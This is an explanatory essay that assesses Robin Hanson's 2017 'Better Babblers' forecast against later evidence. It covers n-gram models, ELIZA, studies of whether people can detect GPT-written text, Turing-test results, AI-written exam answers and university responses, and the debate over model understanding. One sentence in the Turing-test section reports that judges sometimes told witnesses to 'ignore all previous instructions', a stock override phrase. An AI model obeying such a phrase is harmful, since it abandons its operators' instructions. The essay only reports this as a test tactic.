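# Robin Hanson's "Better Babblers" (2017): a prediction about machine-written text and what became of it

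## What did Hanson predict, and what did he mean by babbling?

*Better Babblers* is a short post that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2017 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that much human talk rests on shallow associations between words, that machines would get better at producing such talk, and that people would respond by talking differently. Two years later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it can write by doing this repeatedly. Readers then began to treat Hanson's post as a forecast about language models.

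Hanson has taught economics at George Mason University since 1999. He also has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and, according to his university biography, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA.

### Writing as choosing the next word

The post opens by describing writing as a series of word choices. A writer with a blank page needs a first word, then a second that goes well with the first, then a third that fits those two. Hanson sorts what a writer knows about word combinations by how many words are involved, and calls the levels "correlation orders". The writer can weigh knowledge from several orders when choosing each word.

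That is very nearly a description of an n-gram model, a program that picks the next word from counts of how often short word sequences occur in a body of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, give the usual recipe. For each candidate word w, the program works out how common w is overall, how often it follows the previous word, and how often it follows the previous two words. It then takes a weighted average:

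P̂(w) = a·P(w) + b·P(w | previous word) + c·P(w | previous two words)

Each P on the right is a ratio of counts. P̂ is the combined estimate, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Programmers set the weights to make a second body of text, which they kept out of the counting, as probable as possible.

To illustrate with the word after "weather is", suppose a million-word text contains "is" 10,000 times and "weather is" 50 times, and the weights are a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and c = 0.6.

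| Candidate | Share of all words | Share after "is" | Share after "weather is" | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005 | 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 | 15 / 50 = 0.3 | 0.183 |
| the | 60,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.06 | 800 / 10,000 = 0.08 | 1 / 50 = 0.02 | 0.042 |
| muggy | 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002 | 2 / 10,000 = 0.0002 | 0 / 50 = 0 | 0.00006 |

For "nice" the sum is 0.1 × 0.0005 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.183. Overall, "the" is 120 times as frequent as "nice", but after "is" it is only 8 times as likely. After "weather is", "nice" is 15 times as likely as "the". The word "muggy" shows why the average includes the one-word and two-word counts. It never follows "weather is" in this text, so the three-word counts alone would rule it out, although "the weather is muggy" is good English. The average gives it a probability of about 6 in 100,000.

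To write, the program picks the next word at random, in proportion to these estimates, then moves forward one word and repeats. If it picks "nice", the next choice depends only on "is nice". The word "weather" no longer affects the choice, so nothing keeps the sentence on its subject.

The idea is much older than Hanson's post. Jurafsky and Martin trace the mathematics to Andrey Markov, who used it in 1913 to predict vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Claude Shannon applied it to English in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He began with letters drawn at random, then gave them their English frequencies, then made each letter depend on the one before, and then on the two before, before switching to whole words. When he drew words independently at their natural frequencies, he got "representing and speedily is an good apt or come can different". When he made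 each word depend on the one before, he got "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer".

Shannon did this with an ordinary book. He opened it at random and copied a word, opened it at another page, read until he found the same word, and copied the word after it. He noticed that the resulting text holds together over about twice the range used to generate it, so word pairs produce believable runs of four words or more. He used one order at a time, without the weighted average, and stopped at word pairs because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

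Hanson then extends the scheme to larger units, using the type of the first sentence to predict the type of the second, and the type of the first chapter to predict the type of the next. A letter of condolence (the example is not Hanson's) tends to go from sorrow to a memory of the dead person to an offer of help, and someone who knows only that sequence can write a passable one. He thinks the same breakdown works for music, paintings, interior decoration, computer programs and mathematical theorems. He does not explain who or what sorts the sentences and chapters into types. This is a gap, because a program can count words directly but must recognise a passage as a memory of the dead person before it can count it as one.

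### Where counting runs out

With a huge database, Hanson writes, one can simply read low-order correlations off the data, and the first steps up in order bring large gains. Jurafsky and Martin describe models that learned from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and then predicted new text from the same paper. A model that knew only word frequencies was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 962 equally likely words. Knowing the previous word cut that number to 170, and knowing the previous two cut it to 109.

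A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. A text of a trillion words contains at most a trillion different triples, less than 1% of the possible ones. Most of the missing triples are gibberish, so their absence doesn't matter. But some are good English that nobody happened to write down, and these have the same count of zero as the gibberish. With each further word of context, a larger share of good English has a count of zero.

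Shakespeare's works, for example, contain 884,647 words, counting punctuation marks. Their vocabulary of 29,066 allows about 844 million possible pairs and 7 × 10^17 possible sequences of four, and only a tiny fraction of those sequences appear in the text. A four-word model of Shakespeare therefore has almost nothing to choose from. It has only a handful of continuations for "It cannot be", for instance. Such a model mostly copies its source, and one sentence that Jurafsky and Martin's model generated begins with words taken directly from *King John*.

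Yet in ordinary sentences, a word can depend on one much earlier. In "the keys that I left on the table by the door are missing", the verb is plural because of a word ten places back. Hanson deals with the shortage of data in several steps. Raw frequencies handle the lowest orders, and simple statistical models handle somewhat higher ones. Machine learning can then improve the estimates for the next set, given enough data, "roughly ten million examples per category I'm told". He does not say what counts as a category.

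Machine learning works better than counting because it can apply what it learns about one word to similar words. An n-gram model trained on a thousand examples of "weather is nice" learns nothing from them about "climate is nice". Jurafsky and Martin explain that neural networks give similar internal representations to words that occur in similar contexts, so evidence about one word also helps predict how the other is used.

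Hanson thinks this is enough for some problems, either because data is almost unlimited or because the problem needs only low-order correlations. He lists many games with well-defined rules, many physical tasks that a computer can simulate exactly, and some kinds of translation. He thinks it falls far short of human skill in many other fields, because an important part of what people know in them consists of "very high order correlations", which come from what he calls deep knowledge structures.

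### Deep structure, students and small talk

Hanson uses "deep structure" to mean a connected set of concepts that gives right answers even where the usual word associations suggest wrong ones. He doesn't define it more precisely, but he does offer a test, which is to ask exam questions where the concepts and the associations lead to different answers. By 2017 he had graded student essays for eighteen years, and he writes that most students usually get such questions wrong. He says he tries to teach a deep structure of concepts, but the median student mostly learns which words to use, which of them go together and which combinations sound good.

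An economics question shows how such a test might work (again, the example is not Hanson's). If a frost destroys half the coffee crop, what happens to demand for coffee? A student working by association answers that demand falls, because "higher price" goes with "lower demand" in everyday talk. A student who understands the concepts answers that demand has not changed, since economists use the word to mean how much people would buy at each possible price. Supply has shrunk, so the price has risen and people buy less.

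The test is good because it separates two kinds of knowledge that look identical on easy questions. It is weaker as evidence about students, because Hanson gives an experienced teacher's impression and no scores. A wrong exam answer also shows only that the student failed to use the concepts that day, not that the student lacks them.

Hanson then extends his argument from students to everybody else. He writes that simple correlations also seem sufficient for most polite conversation, such as remarks about nice weather, a mother's illness or how awful the other political party is. He sees mostly simple correlations in inspirational TED talks too, and in what public intellectuals and talk show guests say about subjects they don't understand, such as quantum mechanics and consciousness. He adds that media entertainers don't need to understand deep structures better than their audiences do.

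Hanson defines babbling as "styles of talking (or music, etc.) that rely mostly on low order correlations". He adds that babbling is not meaningless and can entertain, comfort or excite, but that ignorant audiences often mistake it for a sign of deeper understanding than the speaker has.

Hanson's definition doesn't include a number at which an order stops being low. He also leaves open whether babbling is a property of the words or of how the speaker arrived at them. For example, a meteorologist and a parrot can both say that the weather is nice. If babbling is a property of the words, both are babbling. If it depends on how they arrived at the words, a transcript isn't enough to tell, because one would have to know what went on inside the speaker.

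Hanson's example of an early machine babbler is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT and described in *ELIZA* (1966). The program scanned whatever the user typed for a keyword and applied a rule attached to that keyword. It could answer "I am X" with "How long have you been X", whatever X was. Some keywords took priority over others. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because he thought people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind. If ELIZA found no keyword, it gave a stock reply such as "please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about an ordinary subject, such as boats, without seeming ignorant of it.

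Hanson cites ELIZA because it "went surprisingly far using very low order correlations", and he adds that the chatbots of 2017 fooled people best when they stuck to babbling. Weizenbaum found some ELIZA users very hard to convince that they were not talking to a person, even though the largest dictionary he had tried held only about 50 keywords. Hanson's description is slightly loose, since Weizenbaum wrote the rules by hand and did not derive them from word counts, but the rules did tie a stock reply to one or two words of input. Weizenbaum had already drawn a distinction close to Hanson's. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether the listener could draw valid conclusions from the conversation, and that merely keeping it going proved little.

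### The predictions

Hanson's post contains four claims that later events can test:

1. Machines will slowly get better at babbling.
2. They will mimic low-quality student essays better, and schools will have to work harder to stop students from using them.
3. People will move away from the styles of talk that machines can manage, towards talk that makes deep sense, distinctive personal styles, or ironic insider talk.
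4. Low-order correlations are far from enough for human-level skill in many fields.

Hanson also claims that much human talk is already babble. His forecasts don't depend on this claim, which is about the present and needs a different kind of evidence. A machine might match a weak student essay because the essay is shallow, as Hanson supposes, or because the machine has become good at more than shallow correlation, but schools would face the same problem in either case.

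The claim that people will change how they talk is the most original of the four and the vaguest. Hanson reasons that people will want to distinguish themselves from machines, and so will drop whatever machines do well. He would like them to adopt talk that makes sense in terms experts understand, "but alas there are other options". People might cultivate personal styles, much as popular songs changed from tunes that almost anyone could sing to material closely fitted to one performer. Or they might adopt the allusive, ironic talk he saw on Twitter, where only people very near in cultural space can tell whether a phrase is still in fashion, and where artificial babblers may lack the data to keep up. He does not rank these options or say how much of each to expect, so almost any change in how people talk could count as a success. But all three options share a prediction that could prove false,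 which is that simple and predictable speech will become rarer in casual polite conversation, inspirational speeches and the talk of public intellectuals. He allows an exception to this for people talking to machines.

Hanson gives no date or probability for any of this. He writes that machines will "slowly" get better and never uses the word "soon". He also never mentions general AI, a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people can.

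Readers still made that connection quickly. Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, quoted the post at length and applied it to GPT-2, whose samples seemed normal to her when she skimmed and absurd when she concentrated. She thought machine learning at the time generally could not do effortful, explicit reasoning. The common reading of the post since then, that fluent machine text would be no sign of general AI, is an inference. It combines the claim that low-order correlations are not enough with the long timelines Hanson gives elsewhere, as in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he put human-level AI at least a century away. It also assumes, as the post never states outright, that a machine which learns to write fluently will have learned low-order correlations and little else.

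## Did machines learn to write text that passes for human, and did schools have to respond?

### Readers of GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it only to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. The training data was 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. GPT-2 wrote by choosing the next word, as Hanson had described, but it wasn't limited to two or three words of context like an n-gram model, so a subject named in the first sentence could still affect the tenth.

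GPT-2's better samples stayed coherent for a page or more. Others repeated themselves, changed subject without warning or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. About half the samples were reasonable on topics the web covers heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do much worse on technical topics.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, so it released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest. Meanwhile, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain surveyed readers. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The comparison makes GPT-2 look better than it was, because a person had picked which samples to show.

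*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes a later survey by Kreps and McCain in which no person selected which stories to use. Three sizes of GPT-2 each wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each size, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average ratings were 6.07 for the smallest of the three, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest.

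Many of these readers complained that they couldn't follow the logic. One objected that the story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the author was not human. This is weaker evidence that the text passed for human than it may seem, because the open-ended question was about why they had found the story credible or not, and few people in 2019 had reason to suspect a machine.

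For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues recruited 780 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read five passages of a little over 100 words (stories, local news or recipes) and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one. People who saw a mix of human and GPT-2 text were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw a mix of human and GPT-3 text, from GPT-2's 2020 successor, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

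The readers mostly looked at spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well. They often cited the same feature as evidence that a person wrote the text and as evidence that a machine did. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new readers, but the most effective kind raised accuracy only to 55%.

OpenAI's own researchers had a similar result in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Their readers were about 52% accurate on GPT-3 news articles of around 200 words, but about 86% accurate on articles that the researchers had deliberately made bad, so they were paying some attention. Still, a passage of 100 or 200 words leaves little room for contradictions, and people paid small fees for short tasks have little reason to check facts. By 2020, GPT-3 could write a paragraph or two that strangers could not tell from a person's on a quick reading.

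Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that machines would get better at babbling "slowly". OpenAI released GPT-3 three years later, and ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought language models to the general public, less than six years after the post. Hanson gave no dates, so these releases don't strictly refute him, but a school that had planned for slow progress would not have been ready.

### Passing in conversation

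Conversation should be harder to fake than a news story, because the reader can ask questions. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test based on conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, both try to seem human, and the judge must decide which is the person.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Participants took turns as judge and human witness in games of up to five minutes. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game. Jones and Bergen first posted their results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025).

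Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. They also told some to adopt the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, the 1960s program that Hanson had cited, to check that judges could spot a weak machine. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

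| System | Persona? | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who could not tell the machine from the human would pick the machine half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Without the persona, the same model did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so the 73% score is for a model with a carefully selected prompt, not a typical chatbot.

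ELIZA's 23% is partly due to what people expected of AI by then. Some judges took it for human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, and they thought an AI would not be.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either. So the test mostly covered the polite conversation that Hanson had called babble. It strongly supports his forecast that machines would improve at babble, but gives much less evidence about whether they had anything like deep structure.

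Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, each lasting fifteen minutes. Participants exchanged nearly three times as many messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used the newer GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped judges spot ELIZA, but they still couldn't reliably tell either language model from a person. None of the judges were specialists, and Jones and Bergen leave open whether experts, or people with practice and feedback, would do better.

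### Examination answers at Reading

The most direct test of Hanson's second claim, about student essays, took place in a real university examination system. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, set up 33 fake students at the University of Reading in England. In the summer of 2023 they entered 63 submissions written by GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, in five undergraduate psychology examinations. Real students made 1,134 submissions. Students took these examinations at home and could use books and the internet, but the university did not allow AI. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard request for references to the literature. They submitted its answers unchanged, except for removing stray reference lists and adding some basic formatting. The markers did not know about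 the experiment.

Markers flagged 4 of the 63 submissions as suspect and let the other 94% through. They mentioned AI in only two of the four cases. The 94% includes any submissions that markers doubted but did not flag, so they may have suspected more than four.

The remaining AI submissions scored, on average, just over half a class higher than real students' work. British universities sort grades into classes about ten marks wide, and most of GPT-4's work earned one of the top two, a first or an upper second. Only 16% of student submissions beat the median AI grade in the same module.

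Most of the 63 were sets of short answers of up to 200 words each. The other 17 were full essays, and markers flagged none of them. The 14 essays for a second-year module had a higher median grade than the students' essays, but the three for a final-year module scored towards the bottom. Scarfe and colleagues note that the low scores would fit a weakness in the AI's abstract reasoning, but three essays are too few to show it. They also think it very likely that some of the real students had used AI, which makes the comparison of grades less clear.

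Hanson predicted that machines would better mimic "low quality student essays". This was literally correct, since GPT-4 could certainly have written a poor essay on request, but schools faced a larger problem. Machines that could write only weak essays would tempt only students who expected to do badly. At Reading, about five submissions in six scored no higher than the typical AI answer, so most students would have scored no lower by handing in GPT-4's work, and many would have scored higher.

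### Can anyone tell?

Some people can spot AI text reliably. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks…*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. Humans wrote half the articles, which came from eight American publications, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four of the nine freelancers rarely used language models or never used them for writing. These four caught 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about half of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, yet they were still confident in their judgments.

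The other five often used language models for writing or editing. On the first 60 articles, they caught 93% of the AI text and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human text. Across five rounds and 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. They looked for words common in AI text, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They still did well after the researchers had a model paraphrase its articles or try to sound more human.

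This seems to conflict with the Turing test, where judges who often used chatbots did no better than other judges. The most likely explanation is that an article of several hundred words in a model's usual style contains many more clues than a few slangy chat messages from a model playing a role.

The result is also less useful to teachers than it first seems. The near-perfect score came from five people voting, while a teacher usually marks alone. One of the five caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model from late 2024, and none of the 30 it wrote to sound human. Even a small error rate matters in a large course, since a marker who wrongly suspects 3% of honest work would suspect 30 of every 1,000 honest students. A word that is common in machine-written text is also poor evidence at a misconduct hearing.

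Detection software has similar trouble. Pangram, the best commercial detector that Russell and colleagues tried, nearly matched the five readers, but Binoculars, a free detector, caught only 7% of the humanised o1-pro articles at its standard setting. The Economics Network, which supports economics teaching in British universities, warns in an overview updated in November 2026 that detectors produce false positives. It adds that university teachers are confident they can recognise an AI essay but do not seem able to demonstrate that they can.

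### What schools and universities did

The share of students using generative AI for assessments rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025, according to a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, cited by the Economics Network. Most of this use may not have been cheating, since the most common uses were explaining concepts, summarising articles and suggesting research ideas.

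The largest survey of cheating with AI covers more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. Of these, 37% said they used generative AI at least monthly and 9% said they had used it to cheat (Greenwood 2026, *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*). Among daily users, more than one in four said they had cheated with it (Hendrick 2026, *The Death of the University Degree*). But the data come from spring 2024, when AI answers were often shallow and full of mistakes (Kumar 2026, *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It*). The rate of cheating in late 2026 could be much higher.

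Universities have also punished more students. Hendrick cites a *Times* investigation which found that members of the Russell Group, an association of leading British research universities, disciplined about 700 undergraduates for misusing AI in one academic year and more than 2,000 in the next. These figures include only students who were caught, so stricter enforcement may explain some of the increase.

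Universities have mainly responded by watching students work. Princeton had left students unsupervised in examinations since 1893 under an honour code. Bonette (2026) reports in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* that the faculty voted almost unanimously in May 2026 to supervise them. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton professor quoted by AACRAO, the American association of university registrars, said that much of the demand came from students who thought there was too much cheating, and that AI was "the breaking point". Stanford (2026) has permitted supervision of in-person assessments across the university since September. Glasgow has announced a return to in-person examinations, according to Hendrick, and Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) describes deans who are again making students defend their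 work aloud.

In November 2026 the Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, advised them on the same problem, and the *Guardian* summarised the advice as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, objects that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost argues that pen-and-paper methods test students' skills poorly.

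There is some evidence that supervised work can show what students have learned when unsupervised work no longer does. Hendrick describes research by Sina Rismanchian and colleagues on 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, college students spent about 27% less time on word problems that AI can answer. When they later faced the same material under supervision, their odds of answering correctly had fallen by 25%, while unsupervised scores rose sharply. The research covered mathematics, not essay writing, but a teacher who saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were learning more.

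Students may also use AI differently when they expect a later check on their understanding. The Economics Network quotes a March 2026 report by Wonkhe, a British higher education website, based on a survey and focus groups. Students who knew they would have to show their understanding described using AI to test themselves and find counterarguments, which students facing no such check had less reason to do.

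As Hanson expected, universities have had to do more to keep machine-written work out of examinations. Coursework is harder to police, because nobody can supervise weeks of reading and drafting, and some universities now accept AI in it as long as the student acknowledges the help. At Berkeley, the mathematician Richard Borcherds has stopped marking homework for correctness and gives credit for handing it in on time. He told the *California Post* that marking for correctness gave students a huge incentive to use AI and penalised honest students. According to Greenwood, Borcherds concedes that the new system isn't very good but has no better one.

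## Are language models only babbling, and what do they say about general AI?

GPT-4 earned better marks than most Reading students, but the marks don't show how it reached its answers. Hanson's fourth claim was that low-order correlations, the statistical links among a few neighbouring words or sentences, are far from enough for human-level skill in many fields. If language models have learned little else, their fluency is no sign of general AI, so it matters how much more they have learned.

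### What next-word prediction can teach

The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given all the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

An n-gram model looks back only a few words, but a modern language model can look back many thousands. Predicting only the next word therefore doesn't limit how deep its predictions can go, whether the text is a physics paper or a shopping list.

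Suppose a text gives two six-digit numbers and then their product. There are about 810 billion such pairs, so almost none will have appeared in training, and counting which digits followed which won't help. The only way to predict the product's digits reliably is to multiply. Its middle digits depend on most or all of the twelve digits in the two numbers, which is a very high-order correlation.

But a model won't necessarily learn to multiply. Such problems are a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model can predict text well on average and still get them wrong. When OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 in 2020, it got 80% of three-digit additions right but only 9% of five-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so memorization doesn't explain the 80%. But a pupil who could add in columns would not do so much worse with two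 more digits.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen measured how much of a language model's behaviour can be reproduced using counts of short word sequences. He built a large set of rules that each predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a few recent ones. For each passage, he picked the rule that came closest to the model's own prediction. That rule's top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. These figures overstate how well the rules would do on their own, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. A program that wrote with these rules would have to select one without that information, which may take deeper knowledge.

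Models also seem to learn the simple correlations first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose and colleagues generated nonsense from the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and had language models predict it at different stages of training. Early on, the models did about as well as a program that used only those frequencies. Later they got worse at predicting the nonsense, because they now predicted patterns that only real text contains.

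In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same progression in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave words: how common the word is, how often it follows the last few words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the passage.

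So Hanson's account of writing describes most of what these models do with ordinary prose. But an average over all words is a poor guide to the few that matter most. In the question about the frost and the coffee crop, a model could get all the other words right by association and still fail by writing "demand falls" instead of "supply falls".

Hanson's account is less accurate about how much data a machine needs. His figure of ten million examples per category resembles a rule of thumb in the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), who suggested about 5,000 labelled examples per category for acceptable performance and at least 10 million in the whole dataset to match human performance. If this was the rule Hanson had heard, he mistook the total for the number per category. Both numbers are for programs that learn one task from examples labelled for it. Language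 models learn economics, law and cookery from one body of mostly unlabelled text, and what they learn in one field can help in another. By 2023 a language model could get an A on a labour economics midterm, although nobody has written ten million labour economics midterm questions.

### Hanson's test in real examinations

The economist who gave that A was Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason. Caplan had expected ChatGPT to get a C- on his midterm, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans with little comprehension, but it scored 31 out of 100 (*ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, January 2023). Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). Caplan wondered whether his blog post had entered the training data, though friends assured him it had not. He then tried an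 exam from a course he had never taught before, and GPT-4 got the top score (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, 2023).

Two days after that post, Steven Landsburg (2023) of the University of Rochester reported a very different result in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. His questions come close to the test Hanson proposed, because the obvious textbook answer is usually wrong.

| Exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
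|---|---|---|
| Caplan, labour economics | 31/100 (D) | 73/100 (A) |
| Caplan, new policy course | – | 74/90 (A) |
| Landsburg, nine questions | 0/90 | 4/90 |

Part of the gap comes from Caplan's choice of questions. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had written. A model trained on a vast amount of text can often recall such writing. A reader of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, replaced those two scores with GPT-4's average on similar questions and got a total of 63.5, still above the 60 needed for an A.

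GPT-4's lowest score, 3 out of 10, was on the question most like Hanson's test. The question was whether car mechanics' wages rise if the government starts licensing them but the quality of their work doesn't improve. Wages do rise, because licensing reduces the number of mechanics while demand for repairs stays the same. GPT-4 answered that they might not, since customers may not pay more for the same quality. Higher pay does usually go with better work, but the answer here depended on the supply of mechanics.

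Landsburg's question about fruit shows the same trap more clearly. A competitive industry sells apples, a monopolist sells pears, and both cost $1. You like them equally. Which should you buy if you want to conserve society's resources? Competition pushes price down to the cost of production, so the apple uses nearly a dollar's worth of resources. A monopolist charges more than cost, so the pear might use only 80 cents' worth, leaving about 20 cents' worth for something else. Someone answering by association would choose the apple, because textbooks praise competition and criticise monopoly.

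In the version GPT-4 received, the monopolist sold the apples, and GPT-4 chose the competitive pear. In March 2024 Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* reported that Anthropic's model made the same mistake. Claude correctly stated that the competitive price reflects the cost of production and that the monopoly price is above it. The right choice follows from those two facts, but Claude made it only after several rounds of leading questions.

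That August, Landsburg wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the latest ChatGPT still couldn't solve it (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What aspiring economists aren’t being taught*, 2024). He added that most of his second-year students could, but almost none of the lawyers, accountants, entrepreneurs and scientists he had tried it on. So failing the question doesn't distinguish machines from clever people who haven't studied economics.

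It is also unclear how well GPT-4's four marks out of 90 measure what it knew. When someone told it to answer as Landsburg would, it gave what Landsburg called a good, correct answer. He was only mildly impressed, because he wanted a machine that could pick out the right answer, and GPT-4 seemed to report what various people would say. One would expect this from training on human text, since the most likely answer to an exam question is the common one, right or wrong.

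All these tests took place before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Landsburg's questions have been public since 2023, so a later model might succeed by repeating answers from its training data.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, avoided that problem by keeping 60 graduate microeconomics problems private. Each has one correct answer and takes several steps to solve. Akimitsu gave them to 38 language models, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but wasn't. Without the passage, the best model solved 83% of the problems and the average model 59%. Matching familiar phrases would rarely produce the right answer to a new problem of this kind, so even the average score is strong evidence that the models do more than babble.

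But the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. Models rated the problems as easier when the passage was included, though they got more of them wrong. This is good evidence that misleading associations still affect models that can do the economics. It doesn't show that people are harder to mislead, because no human took the test. Akimitsu also ran every model at its default setting, which may understate what some can do when they reason for longer.

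Law professors at Maryland have graded models on the same curve as their students. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 earned grades from B to A+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The newer GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better in 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. Since o3 already earned some of the highest grades available, ordinary exams may leave little room to measure further progress.

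After ChatGPT's D, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, an A- counts as an A. GPT-4's A did not settle the bet, and Caplan refused to concede, though he put his chance of winning at only 10–15%. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the exam himself and also gave it an A, but he wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could get an A on five exams out of six.

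### The argument about understanding

Critics have been finding failures like these since GPT-2. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) gave the model simple passages to complete. In one, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2's completion put seventeen frogs on the log. Marcus concluded that predicting words doesn't give a system a model of the world. Later models solve the frog problem easily, so such examples go out of date quickly.

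In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues looked for a more general pattern by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but failed about 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example of a concept they had just defined. One model explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then supplied a word that didn't rhyme. People rarely make that mistake, so a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. Hanson had made a similar complaint about students who know which words go together but can't use the concepts.

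The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues found that even a model's right answers can give a misleading picture of how it reasons. Their paper, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger and colleagues 2025), used puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text. But when the researchers also asked for the rule, the models gave the intended one far less often than people did and often relied on surface features. Researchers call such a mixture of strengths and odd weaknesses "jagged" intelligence.

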